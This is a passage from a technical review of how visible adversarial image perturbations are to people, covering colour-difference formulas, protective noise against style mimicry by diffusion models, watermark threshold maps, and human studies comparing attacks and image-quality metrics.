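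Zhao and colleagues also accounted for texture by multiplying each pixel's colour difference by 1 − σ, where σ is the local standard deviation scaled to between 0 and 1. Differences in rough areas then count for less, and in an example picture the noise moved out of the smooth regions.

In *DASH*, Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) criticise PerC-AL for needing manual tuning. Its step sizes do have to be set by hand, and Zhao and colleagues started with a smaller colour step when any wrong class would do. DASH instead learns how to mix the outputs of ten standard attacks to fool the model while keeping SSIM high. This avoids tuning a colour step but replaces a colour measure with SSIM, whose brightness term barely responds to fine noise.

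### A formula for patches applied to pixels

The main objection to all these attacks is that CIEDE2000 measures colour differences between large, uniform patches. The CIE recommends it for samples that cover at least four degrees of the visual field and touch along an edge. A screen pixel at normal viewing distance covers about 0.024 degrees.

The difference matters because the eye merges fine detail. Suppose that neighbouring pixels on a grey of code 128 alternate between 120 and 136. Each pixel differs from the original by about 3 units, which is usually considered visible at a glance. From far enough away, the pixels merge into a grey with only 0.5% more light than the original and a lightness about 0.1 units higher. The formula can therefore greatly overstate how visible fine noise is. The error is probably larger for colour than for brightness, since the eye resolves fine patterns of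 colour less well than fine patterns of light and dark. JPEG files commonly store colour at a lower resolution for this reason.

A second problem is that adding up the pixels ignores where they are. If 10,000 pixels each change by 2 units, C₂ is 200 whether they are scattered across the picture or form a 100 by 100 square, though the square would be much easier to notice. PerC-AL may be prone to this problem, because in the ImageNet comparison it changed the images' low-frequency content (their broad areas of tone and colour) more than twice as much as C&W did.

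Zhao and colleagues' green patch partly addresses this concern, because its noise varied from pixel to pixel and, by their account, the ranking of green and blue still held. But they judged only one such patch, and judged it themselves, which isn't enough to show that the formula ranks noise correctly across colours and brightnesses. A better remedy, which they do not use, is S-CIELAB, an extension of CIELAB. It blurs the image to imitate the eye's loss of fine detail, with more blur for colour than for brightness, before computing the differences.

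The objection is weaker for *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, which shifts colours across the whole image instead of adding separate noise to each pixel. A blue sky then changes as one large area, much like the samples used to develop the formula. But viewers would rarely have the original sky beside it for comparison, so they could still miss a shift that is visible according to the formula.

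## Protective noise on artworks and watermarks

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Anyone can fine-tune such a model on a handful of an artist's works to produce new pictures in that artist's style. Some artists therefore add adversarial noise to the images they publish, so that a model trained on them learns a distorted version of the style.

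Visible noise harms these artists more than it harms an attacker. An attacker only needs to avoid making viewers suspicious, but an artist publishes the noisy copy for people who look at the picture for its own sake. The artist also can't confine the noise to a small part of the picture. In a test for Impasto, a protection method from 2024, only the face in an artwork was protected, and the model still learned the style from the unprotected areas. Impasto therefore covers the whole picture and varies the strength of the noise from place to place.

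### Impasto's visibility maps

Impasto is an add-on to existing protection methods. Its developers mainly combined it with PhotoGuard, which makes the model's compressed version of the picture resemble an unrelated image, and AdvDM, which increases the errors of the network that removes the noise. Both already limit the largest change to any pixel. Impasto adds a penalty, so the search minimises

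L(x + δ) + ‖M · δ‖,

where L is the base method's own loss and M is a map with values near 1 where people easily see a change and near 0 where they don't. The same noise therefore costs more in a sensitive area than in a tolerant one.

M combines five maps. The luminance-adaptation map applies the Chou and Li curve to the average of each block of three by three pixels, so it allows the most noise on black and the least at middle grey. The contrast-masking map uses the formula

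CM = 0.115 · 16 · LC^2.4 / (LC² + 26²),

where LC is the local contrast. Contrasts of 10, 50 and 100 code values give thresholds of 0.6, 6.9 and 10.9. Chou and Li's straight-line rule gives 1.2, 5.8 and 11.5, so the newer formula allows less noise on faint texture and slightly more on moderate texture.

The third map uses a contrast-sensitivity function, which describes how well people see patterns of different fineness. The function's value is 0.98 for patterns of up to about 8 cycles per degree of the visual field, 0.50 at 20 cycles and 0.19 at 30. Noise that alternates from pixel to pixel on an ordinary screen has about 21 cycles per degree, so by this function the eye's sensitivity to it is a little under half the maximum. The other two maps measure the standard deviation and the entropy (unpredictability) in nine-by-nine-pixel blocks.

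Impasto rescales each map to a range of 0 to 1. Its developers found that using these continuous values as multipliers halved the noise on average and weakened the protection. They now rank the values, divide them into four equal groups, and assign the groups 1, 0.85, 0.72 and 0.61. If these numbers multiply the noise, its average strength is about 80% of the original, and the most tolerant quarter of the picture gets 1.6 times as much noise as the most sensitive quarter. The Chou and Li curve varies more than this, by a factor of 6.7.

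Ranking also discards the absolute thresholds. On smooth greys between codes 130 and 140, the curve's threshold rises by only 0.2 code values, but the luminance map still sorts these greys into four groups. The brightest group would get 1.6 times as much noise as the darkest, although people would see the same noise almost equally well in both.

Finally, Impasto averages the five maps and adjusts their weights for each artwork during the search, to reduce the visible noise while keeping the protection close to that of the plain average. An early version of the published algorithm multiplies the finished noise by M, which would preserve the noise where people see it best. This is probably a notation error, since the accompanying text describes the opposite.

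### What each map contributed

The developers tested Impasto on 150 paintings by 15 artists and 150 character images from 15 cartoons. They measured visible change with DISTS, where a lower score means less change. They measured protection with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares sets of images using features from a neural network. Here a higher FID is better, because the imitations differ more from the real works. The table gives the results for paintings with PhotoGuard as the base method.

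| Noise | DISTS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, full strength | 0.212 | 299.1 |
| Uniform, weaker | 0.181 | 277.6 |
| Luminance map only | 0.175 | 284.7 |
| Contrast-masking map only | 0.169 | 280.8 |
| Contrast-sensitivity map only | 0.172 | 273.2 |
| Average of five maps | 0.170 | 277.9 |
| Five maps with refinement | 0.171 | 286.8 |
| Random starting map | 0.170 | 278.1 |

Of the five maps used alone, the luminance map gave the best protection and the worst image quality. The developers suggest that many artworks consist largely of very dark or very bright areas, where this map allows strong noise even on a plain sky. Contrast masking gave better image quality with slightly less protection. The main ablations never remove the luminance map while keeping the other four, so its contribution to the finished method is unknown.

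The luminance map beat the weaker uniform noise on both scores, but the random starting map did too, so the luminance map's advantage may not come from placing noise by brightness. The random map also matched the average of the five visibility maps almost exactly. Shirian and Vadaei's shuffled map had a similar effect on classifiers.

With refinement, the visibility maps gave better protection than the random map, with an FID almost 9 points higher, but DISTS was practically the same. The developers suggest that the maps direct noise to textured areas that are important for learning the style and where viewers have trouble seeing it. DISTS may not capture a reduction in visibility, so the scores don't show whether people see less noise than with a random map.

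Small differences in FID may also mean little. The developers acknowledge that FID can be inconsistent with so few test images. Changing how often Impasto refines its map moved FID by up to 5 points, which is more than the gap between the luminance and contrast-masking maps.

### The complete method

The full method also penalises changes in LPIPS and in the picture's broad tones. It rewards similarity to the phrase "Noise-free image" as measured by CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text. These extra terms lowered DISTS from 0.171 to 0.159 but also reduced FID from 286.8 to 279.2. Much of the final improvement in image quality therefore comes from these terms rather than the visibility maps. A further step adjusts the overall strength according to how hard it seems to be to protect each artwork.

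The next table compares each base method alone and with Impasto, at strengths chosen to give similar protection.

| Pictures and base method | DISTS, alone | DISTS, with Impasto | FID, alone | FID, with Impasto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, PhotoGuard | 0.181 | 0.159 | 277.6 | 279.3 |
| Paintings, AdvDM | 0.167 | 0.136 | 269.0 | 271.6 |
| Cartoons, PhotoGuard | 0.249 | 0.207 | 155.9 | 157.8 |
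| Cartoons, AdvDM | 0.241 | 0.231 | 153.5 | 154.0 |

Impasto improved DISTS in all four comparisons, though only slightly for cartoons with AdvDM. When the developers approximately matched image quality instead, Impasto raised FID by 2.4 to 9.3 points. This is a fairer test than comparing against full-strength noise, because Impasto can't score better just by adding less noise.

The developers also ran an A/B preference test, in which people compared pictures protected by PhotoGuard or AdvDM with and without Impasto. They report that people preferred the versions with Impasto. This shows which version looks better, but not whether people would notice the noise in a single picture. Because the test used the complete method, the preference could also come from the texture maps or extra penalties rather than brightness. The developers describe the remaining artefacts as nearly invisible unless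 a viewer examines the picture closely.

Weak noise in sensitive areas is also easier to remove. At similar image quality, blurring the protected pictures cut Impasto's FID advantage over PhotoGuard from 4.9 points to 1.1. JPEG compression and added random noise weakened all the protection methods.

Computing the noise is also slow. Existing software for artists can take 30 to 60 minutes to protect one 512 by 512 pixel picture on an ordinary processor. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (Ahn, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reduces the delay by computing perturbations in advance and combining them to suit each picture.

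### The threshold map in watermarking

An invisible watermark is information hidden in a picture so that people don't notice it but a program can detect it. The watermark's owner faces nearly the same trade-off as the artist, since a stronger mark usually survives editing better but is easier to see.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) applies the Chou and Li thresholds to a related task called active indexing. A platform that searches for copies of known images stores a short numerical summary of each one. Approximating these summaries makes the search about 500 times faster, but it then misses many edited copies. Active indexing changes an image before publication so that its summary lies closer to the stored approximation. Like a watermark, the change has to be invisible and survive editing, but it carries no message. *Active Image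 Indexing* (2022) describes the same method and threshold map.

The altered image is

I = I₀ + α · H · tanh(δ),

where I₀ is the original, α the overall strength and H the visibility threshold at each pixel. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, so no change can exceed αH. H combines the Chou and Li curve with contrast masking by the same formula as the spatial attack in *Perception Improvement for Free*, and the curve again lacks the "+ 3" in its dark half. The contrast-masking term is Impasto's, but with local contrast measured by a Sobel filter, which detects changes in brightness across and down the image.

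Fernandez then multiplies H by a weight for each colour channel. The weight is 0.072 divided by the channel's share of a pixel's grey value, which is 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue. The weights come to 0.24, 0.12 and 0.63, so blue may change about five times as much as green. The table shows the largest changes allowed on smooth grey surfaces, calculated from the formula as printed with α = 3, the setting in the main experiments.

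| Grey code value | H | Red limit | Green limit | Blue limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 19.4 |
| 128 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 230 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 10.3 |

If all three channels change by their full limit in the same direction, the grey value shifts by 3 × 3 × 0.072 · H, or 0.65H. The mark therefore stays below the threshold in brightness, unlike the noise in *Perception Improvement for Free*. But the weights don't prevent colour shifts, and a change in blue alone tints a grey surface.

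### Visibility and detection

On 10,000 images, the marks had an average PSNR of 43.8 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 1.6 code values. The largest change in each image averaged 14.5 code values. In an example, Fernandez found uniform noise limited to four code values more visible than the mark, especially on the sea and sky, even though its largest change was smaller. He based this on example pictures, not a test with viewers. He also found that LPIPS captured brightness and texture effects less well than the threshold map at such low noise levels.

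To measure detection, Fernandez searched for edited copies among a million images. Averaged over the different edits, the correct original came first in 45% of searches without active indexing and 75% with it. For copies with random combinations of edits, the rate rose from 13% to 32%. Average precision, which also penalises false matches, roughly doubled. Much stronger noise, with a PSNR of 30 decibels (a typical change of 8 code values), brought only a moderate further gain, to three times the average precision for unmarked images.

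These figures don't show how much the threshold map itself affects detection. *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) comes closer to showing this by adding such a map to a message watermark and adjusting the strength to keep PSNR and SSIM similar. The map greatly reduced visible artefacts, and the program still read and located the mark about as well. *CASIAL* (2026) compares another watermark with and without a threshold map, both at a PSNR of about 40.8 decibels. The map raised SSIM from 0.967 to 0.978 and lowered LPIPS from 0.020 to 0.007.

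Because the amount of noise hardly changed, the improvement in *CASIAL* must come from where the noise was placed. The map shifted strong noise from smooth backgrounds, where the watermark tended to put it, towards areas that hide it better. This is stronger evidence for threshold maps than Impasto's comparison with full-strength noise, but it doesn't separate the effects of brightness and texture. SSIM also penalises noise less in textured areas, whether or not viewers find it less visible there.

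### Opposite rules for shadows

Impasto's luminance map and Fernandez's threshold both allow more noise in smooth dark areas than in mid-tones, whereas a limit proportional to brightness allows less. The curve rises at both the dark and bright ends, but descriptions can obscure this by mentioning only one. Fernandez mentions the eye's lower sensitivity on dark backgrounds, while *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024), which uses a similar map, mentions its lower sensitivity in bright regions.

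Watermarking also has an older rule that favours bright areas. *Watermark Embedding and Detection* (2007) sets out a model by Watson that divides an image into blocks and multiplies each block's threshold by

(average of the block / average of the image)^0.649.

A block twice as bright may therefore carry 1.57 times as much noise. The model also raises the threshold in textured areas, with an exponent of about 0.7, close to the one Legge measured for contrast masking.

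The rules differ widely for the earlier picture, which has a smooth shadow at code 30 and a smooth lit half at code 180. The table leaves out texture and shows how much noise each rule allows in the shadow per code value of noise in the lit half.

| Rule | Noise in the shadow |
|---|---|
| Proportional to the code value | 0.17 |
| Watson's exponent of 0.649 | 0.31 |
| Impasto, luminance map only | at most 1.6 |
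| Fernandez's formula as printed | 2.1 |
| Chou and Li curve | 2.8 |

The two newer designs thus depend on the high visibility threshold that the Chou and Li curve gives for dark areas, which may not hold on a modern screen in a dark room. The risk of visible noise is probably greatest in cartoons with large areas of flat colour. The texture maps hardly distinguish one flat area from another, so the luminance map has more influence there, and the strongest noise goes into solid black areas.

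## What people notice when attacks are compared

The rules for placing noise differ most in smooth shadows. In the half-lit example picture, the ratio of noise allowed in the shadow to noise allowed in the lit half is about 16 times as high under the Chou and Li curve as under a limit proportional to brightness. Tests with viewers could show which rule hides noise better, but only if the attacks fool the model equally well and handle texture the same way. The result also depends on what the viewers are asked.

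### What a viewer has to decide

In a side-by-side rating test, viewers see the original and the attacked image and grade the difference. The usual scale comes from television engineering: imperceptible (5), perceptible but not annoying (4), slightly annoying (3), annoying (2) and very annoying (1). Only the step from 5 to 4 concerns the visibility threshold, and averaging can hide how many viewers crossed it. An average of 4.5 could result if half the viewers saw faint noise and half saw none, or if one in eight found the noise very annoying and the rest saw nothing. Ratings therefore work better for ranking attacks whose noise people can see than for finding the threshold.

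In a second kind of test, viewers see the same pair and say only whether the two images are identical. This measures visibility directly, but the answer also depends on how sure a viewer wants to be before saying "different". The test therefore needs some identical pairs to measure false alarms.

When viewers see a single image and judge whether it is clean or altered, the test measures whether they suspect alteration. They may see the noise clearly but attribute it to the camera, so the result doesn't give a threshold for seeing it.

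Two-alternative forced choice removes the viewer's caution from the result. The viewer sees the original and the attacked image in random order, knows that exactly one carries noise, and has to pick it. Someone who sees nothing must guess and is right 50% of the time. If a viewer sees the noise in a share p of the trials and guesses in the rest, the share of correct answers is

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

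In this simple model, the usual threshold of 75% correct means the viewer sees the noise in half of the trials. Scores close to 50% take many answers to distinguish from guessing. If the true rate is 55%, a researcher needs about 780 independent answers for an 80% chance of ruling out guessing at the 5% significance level.

The choice of test also changes what "invisible" means. In *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, Zhang, Li and colleagues attack models that predict how good an image looks. They ask viewers whether an attacked image and its original look identical, and count the noise as below the just noticeable difference if viewers fail to tell the images apart 75% of the time. If viewers really see the noise in the other 25% of trials, they would score 62.5% in a two-alternative forced-choice test by guessing on the rest, which is below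 the usual threshold but clearly better than guessing on every trial.

### With and without the original

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, tested the same attacks with and without the original image. They ran 20 published attacks on six image collections. Ten were adversarial perturbations, with a default budget of eight code values where the attack required a budget. The other ten were backdoor attacks, which make a model respond to a planted pattern such as a small patch or a colour filter. Computer-science students at three institutions gave 30,369 answers in 1,526 questionnaires.

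The last column of the table is the share of correct answers that these rates would give if half the images were attacked.

| What viewers saw | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Correct on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image beside its original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 85% |
| The image alone, after three clean examples | 62.2% | 12.5% | 75% |
| The image alone, without examples | 67.9% | 23.7% | 72% |

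Seeing the original image made a large difference for attacks that alter the whole picture in a plausible way. Viewers flagged an Instagram-style colour filter 98.6% of the time when the original was shown beside it, but only 33% to 39% of the time without the original.

Viewers flagged more attacked images when they had no clean examples than when they had three. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the belief that attacks easily fool people who don't know the data. But false alarms nearly doubled, and accuracy on an equal mix of attacked and clean images would have fallen slightly. Without the examples, viewers were more suspicious but no better at telling attacked images from clean ones.

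The false-alarm rate also depended heavily on the pictures. When shown no examples, viewers flagged 48.8% of the clean images in MNIST-M, which sets handwritten digits on patches of photographs. For ImageNet photographs, the rate stayed below 5.5% in all three tests.

The noise-based perturbations were among the harder attacks to spot, but viewers still flagged 62.0% of them beside the original and 49.4% after seeing clean examples. The C&W attack, which minimises its noise, was spotted much less often than most, at 23.3% beside the original. Liu and colleagues conclude that a budget of eight code values is too large to go unnoticed, and the later bird survey supports this.

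The researchers also tried to recruit participants through Mechanical Turk but gave up after 200 questionnaires. Detection rates among these participants were close to 50% even for control pairs that were identical or completely different. Without those controls, careless answers could have looked like evidence that the attacks were hard to see.

### Matching the strength of the attacks

An attack can rank as less visible than others only because it succeeds less often. *Hide and Seek* mostly used the attacks' published settings and did not adjust them to succeed equally often, so its ranking reflects both visibility and strength.

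In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) chose attack strengths to get examples from every part of the rating scale. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 attacked images. For the fast gradient sign method, the budget ran from half a code value to 102. Eighteen observers with tested eyesight rated each image beside its original on the five-grade scale, in a mid-grey room with controlled lighting. They sat seven picture heights from the screen, where a pixel covers about 0.027 degrees of the visual field. This design works well for checking image-quality metrics, but it can't show which attack is least visible at a given success rate.

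Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, matched the strength of the two attacks they compared. They applied both to the same 80 photographs, repeating small steps until the classifier was 99% certain of the same wrong class. One attack changed all pixels by equal steps. The other changed only pixels in areas of high entropy, where nearby grey values are varied and hard to predict. This second attack needs more steps, so it changes the affected pixels more.

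Thirty-five participants saw 240 pairs of images for five seconds each and judged whether the two images were identical. A third of the pairs were true duplicates, a third had uniform noise and a third had masked noise, so each condition received 2,800 answers. On average, participants called the masked pairs identical more than half the time and the uniform pairs less than half the time. The standardised difference was 2.29, which is very large. Since both attacks reached the same certainty, the difference is good evidence that placement alone can make noise harder to notice.

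The paper's results don't support its conclusion that people did not perceive the masked images as different. In its statistical tests, participants called masked pairs identical significantly less often than true duplicates. The duplicates are the right comparison, rather than the 50% level for random responses that the paper also uses, because a viewer who sees no difference will almost always answer "identical".

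Zhang and colleagues take the opposite approach, holding visibility down and looking for the most damage. Their attack on a quality model f maximises

−D(x, x₀) + λ · (f(x) − q)²,

where x₀ is the original, x the attacked image, D a measure of the difference between them, and q the original's average rating by viewers. A larger λ puts more weight on damage and less on similarity. The attack produces a series of images with different values of λ. Viewers pick out those below the JND, and the researchers keep the one that changes the model's prediction most.

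Psychologists often find thresholds with a staircase, which weakens the stimulus after each detection and strengthens it after each miss. Zhang and colleagues do not use one because it relies on stronger settings always being easier to see. In their attack, a larger λ usually, but not always, makes the noise more visible.

All four quality models tested were vulnerable, although the images that fooled one model did not fool the others. None of the four choices for D (the largest change, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS) is a brightness-dependent limit. The same procedure could compare such limits by measuring how much damage noise can do under each one while remaining invisible to viewers.

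They used viewers because, they argue, no formula reliably predicts the JND for photographs, which depends on the picture, the type of noise and the viewing conditions together. This problem also bears on attacks built on the Chou and Li curve. Researchers have tested the existing formulas only on simple changes such as compression, while an attack can search for noise that a formula misjudges.

### Separating brightness from texture

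The largest set of ratings comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*. They applied 12 attacks to 400 photographs and kept the 10,586 attacked images that fooled the classifier. Each image received ratings from 15 of the 60 observers, who saw it beside its original under ordinary indoor lighting. A pixel covered about 0.028 degrees of visual angle, nearly the same as in the 2019 study.

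Observers first had five seconds to decide whether they could see a difference. If they could, they graded how annoying it was on a scale from 0 to 80. If they couldn't, they opened a grey map of the difference and amplified it by 5 to 20 times. The score then ranged from 80 to 100, and was higher the more amplification it took for the noise to appear.

This extended scale separates attacks that would all count as imperceptible on the five-grade scale. But it is a poor test of brightness-dependent noise, because the map contains only the difference between the images. A grey change of five code values, amplified 20 times, gives a value of 100 in the map whether it came from a shadow or a highlight. The shadow-adaptive attack allows 5.65 code values in the lit half of the example picture, where the matching uniform attack allows 3.29. The adaptive attack's noise would therefore appear in the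 map at a lower amplification and get a worse score, even if nobody could see either attack in the picture.

| Study | Brightness-dependent attack | Equal attack strength | Results by image brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fezza and colleagues | None | No, strengths cover the rating scale | No |
| Göpfert and colleagues | None, but one follows texture | Yes, 99% certainty | No |
| *Hide and Seek* | None | No, mostly published settings | No, only by dataset and content |
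| *Stealthiness Assessment* | None | No, but every image fooled the classifier | No |

None of these four studies separates the effect of brightness from that of texture. Göpfert and colleagues come closest to the right design, but they vary the placement of the noise by texture. *Hide and Seek* supports their result, since viewers found noise harder to spot in ImageNet's complex scenes than on plain backgrounds.

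Some of the evidence on texture may also reflect brightness. *Hide and Seek* gives blue sky and white walls as examples of backgrounds where noise is easy to see. Both are smooth, but they are also usually bright, and a limit proportional to brightness allows the strongest noise in bright areas.

The entropy mask has a similar problem in shadows. If its threshold of 4.2 is in bits, an area needs the equivalent of about 18 equally common grey values to receive noise. Grass with 24 such values has an entropy of 4.6 bits, so it receives noise. In a deep shadow that cuts every code value to a third, the same grass has about eight distinct values, or 3 bits, and receives none. The mask therefore tends to keep noise out of dark areas, even though its formula has no brightness term.

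The ratings in *Stealthiness Assessment* could provide a first test without new viewers. The dataset is public, and its photographs vary in brightness and texture. Among images attacked with the same uniform budget, a researcher could compare the scores of dark and bright photographs with similar texture. The comparison should consider only whether observers saw a difference in the first five seconds, to avoid the problem with the amplified map. Sorting whole photographs by brightness would be only a rough test, as with the neural-site data.

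### Showing that people don't notice

A test that finds no significant difference between clean and attacked images doesn't prove that people can't tell them apart, because the test may have had too few viewers. *Scooter* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin within which a difference is too small to matter. The data must then show that the true difference lies inside that margin, so a small or careless study can't pass just by being inconclusive.

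Scooter is a framework for testing unrestricted attacks, which have no fixed limit on how much they change an image and may recolour an object. Each participant rates 50 clean and 50 attacked photographs, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passes if the average ratings of clean and attacked images differ by no more than 0.2. The researchers based this margin on how much the clean ratings varied when they repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants from their data.

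Participants must first pass a colour-vision test. They must also pick the modified image in at least five of six pairs, which is a forced choice, unlike the main test. In the first experiment, 17 of 128 recruits failed the colour test even though the recruiting website had already filtered out people who reported colour blindness. Researchers running an online study without such a test could include these viewers unknowingly.

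The table gives the results for three attacks that change colours.

| Attack | Participants | Clean images | Attacked images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv, shifts hue and saturation | 74 | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv, recolours regions with a network | 61 | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool, uses colours from real scenes | 61 | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

The differences are about 10 to 14 times the margin. Three attacks based on diffusion models also failed, for a total of six visible attacks and 346 participants. SemanticAdv, the simplest of the three colour attacks, came closest to looking real, although Fazlija and colleagues had expected more sophisticated attacks to look more convincing.

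These results support the finding in *Hide and Seek* that most attacks are noticeable. They also weaken its suggestion that SemanticAdv, which both studies tested, could fool people without the original image for comparison. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because Scooter's attacks had to fool a classifier trained to resist adversarial noise, which may have required larger changes.

Scooter doesn't test brightness-dependent limits either. SemanticAdv keeps "value" constant while it shifts the hue, but value is only the largest of the three colour channels. Changing pure green to pure blue leaves value unchanged but cuts the luminance by 90%.

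The equivalence test would suit brightness-dependent noise well. In a forced-choice version, the researcher could set a limit, such as 55% correct, and require evidence that the true rate is lower. The study could be affordable, since Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a Scooter study of one attack costs about £215.

### How well metrics agree with viewers

Three of the studies also measured how closely image-quality metrics match human judgement. The table gives rank correlations, with the sign dropped. A value of 1 means the metric and the viewers rank the images or attacks in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

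| Measure | Fezza and colleagues | *Hide and Seek*, beside original | *Hide and Seek*, alone without examples | *Stealthiness Assessment* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| SSIM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| LPIPS | not tested | 0.78 | 0.59 | not listed |
| l-2 norm | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| l-infinity norm | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The results of Fezza and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that norms are unsuitable for judging visibility and that metrics do better because they model human vision. The best of the fifteen metrics, Most Apparent Distortion, does model vision and reached 0.97. But PSNR, which doesn't, came second, ahead of SSIM. For images of equal size, PSNR depends only on the l-2 norm, so it must rank the images the same way the norm does.

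Later studies confirm that the l-infinity norm is a poor guide to visibility, and that PSNR correlates with viewers' judgments at least as well as SSIM does when viewers can see the original image. All the correlations in *Hide and Seek* are weaker when viewers can't see the original. This is expected, because the metrics measure distance from that image.

The 2019 values are also high largely because of the choice of images. When the noise ranges from half a code value to 102, almost any measure of its size will put the extremes in the right order. Agreement over such a range is little evidence that a measure can correctly rank two attacks with similar amounts of noise in different places.

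*Stealthiness Assessment* gives an example where PSNR ranks two attacked images in the opposite order from human observers. An image attacked with the fast gradient sign method had a PSNR of 28.35 decibels, and one attacked with a method that also warps the picture slightly had 27.36, so PSNR favours the first. Observers gave the first image 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second 0.58.

The same paper presents a neural network trained on the observers' scores. The network reached a correlation of 0.98 on images not used in training, but further noise of only about 1.3 code values raised its scores by 0.09 to 0.20 on average. Its developers therefore recommend it for judging finished images and advise against using it to guide an attack.

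### Why a better score is weak evidence

Even a fairly strong correlation leaves many pairs of attacks in the wrong order. *Hide and Seek* also reports Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. Ignoring ties, PSNR put about 84% of pairs in the same order as viewers did when they had the original, and 70% when they saw single images without examples. A small improvement in PSNR could easily come with more visible noise.

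The evidence is weaker still for attacks that redistribute noise by brightness, because PSNR doesn't depend on where the noise is. In the half-lit picture, noise at the shadow-adaptive limits (0.94 code values in the shadow and 5.65 in the light) has a PSNR of 36.0 decibels. Swapping the two limits leaves the PSNR unchanged, but on an ideal screen in a dark room, it raises the largest relative change in light from about 7% to 34%. Viewers would notice the swapped version much sooner if Weber's law holds, but they would notice the original sooner if the Chou and Li curve is right.

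Other metrics do respond to brightness, but not necessarily as the eye does. In *Hide and Seek*, the spectral angle mapper, a measure from satellite imaging, had the same correlation as PSNR, 0.82. The mapper treats each pixel's red, green and blue values as an arrow and measures the angle between the old and new arrows. Multiplying all three values by the same factor doesn't change the arrow's direction, so an attack that brightened every pixel by 10% would get a perfect score, although a viewer could easily see the change beside the original.

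SSIM, by contrast, penalises a shift in average brightness more in dark areas. A brightness-dependent attack can therefore score better or worse depending on how a metric treats dark pixels. The correlations with human judgement don't show whether that treatment is right, because none of the attacks used to calculate them varied its noise by brightness.
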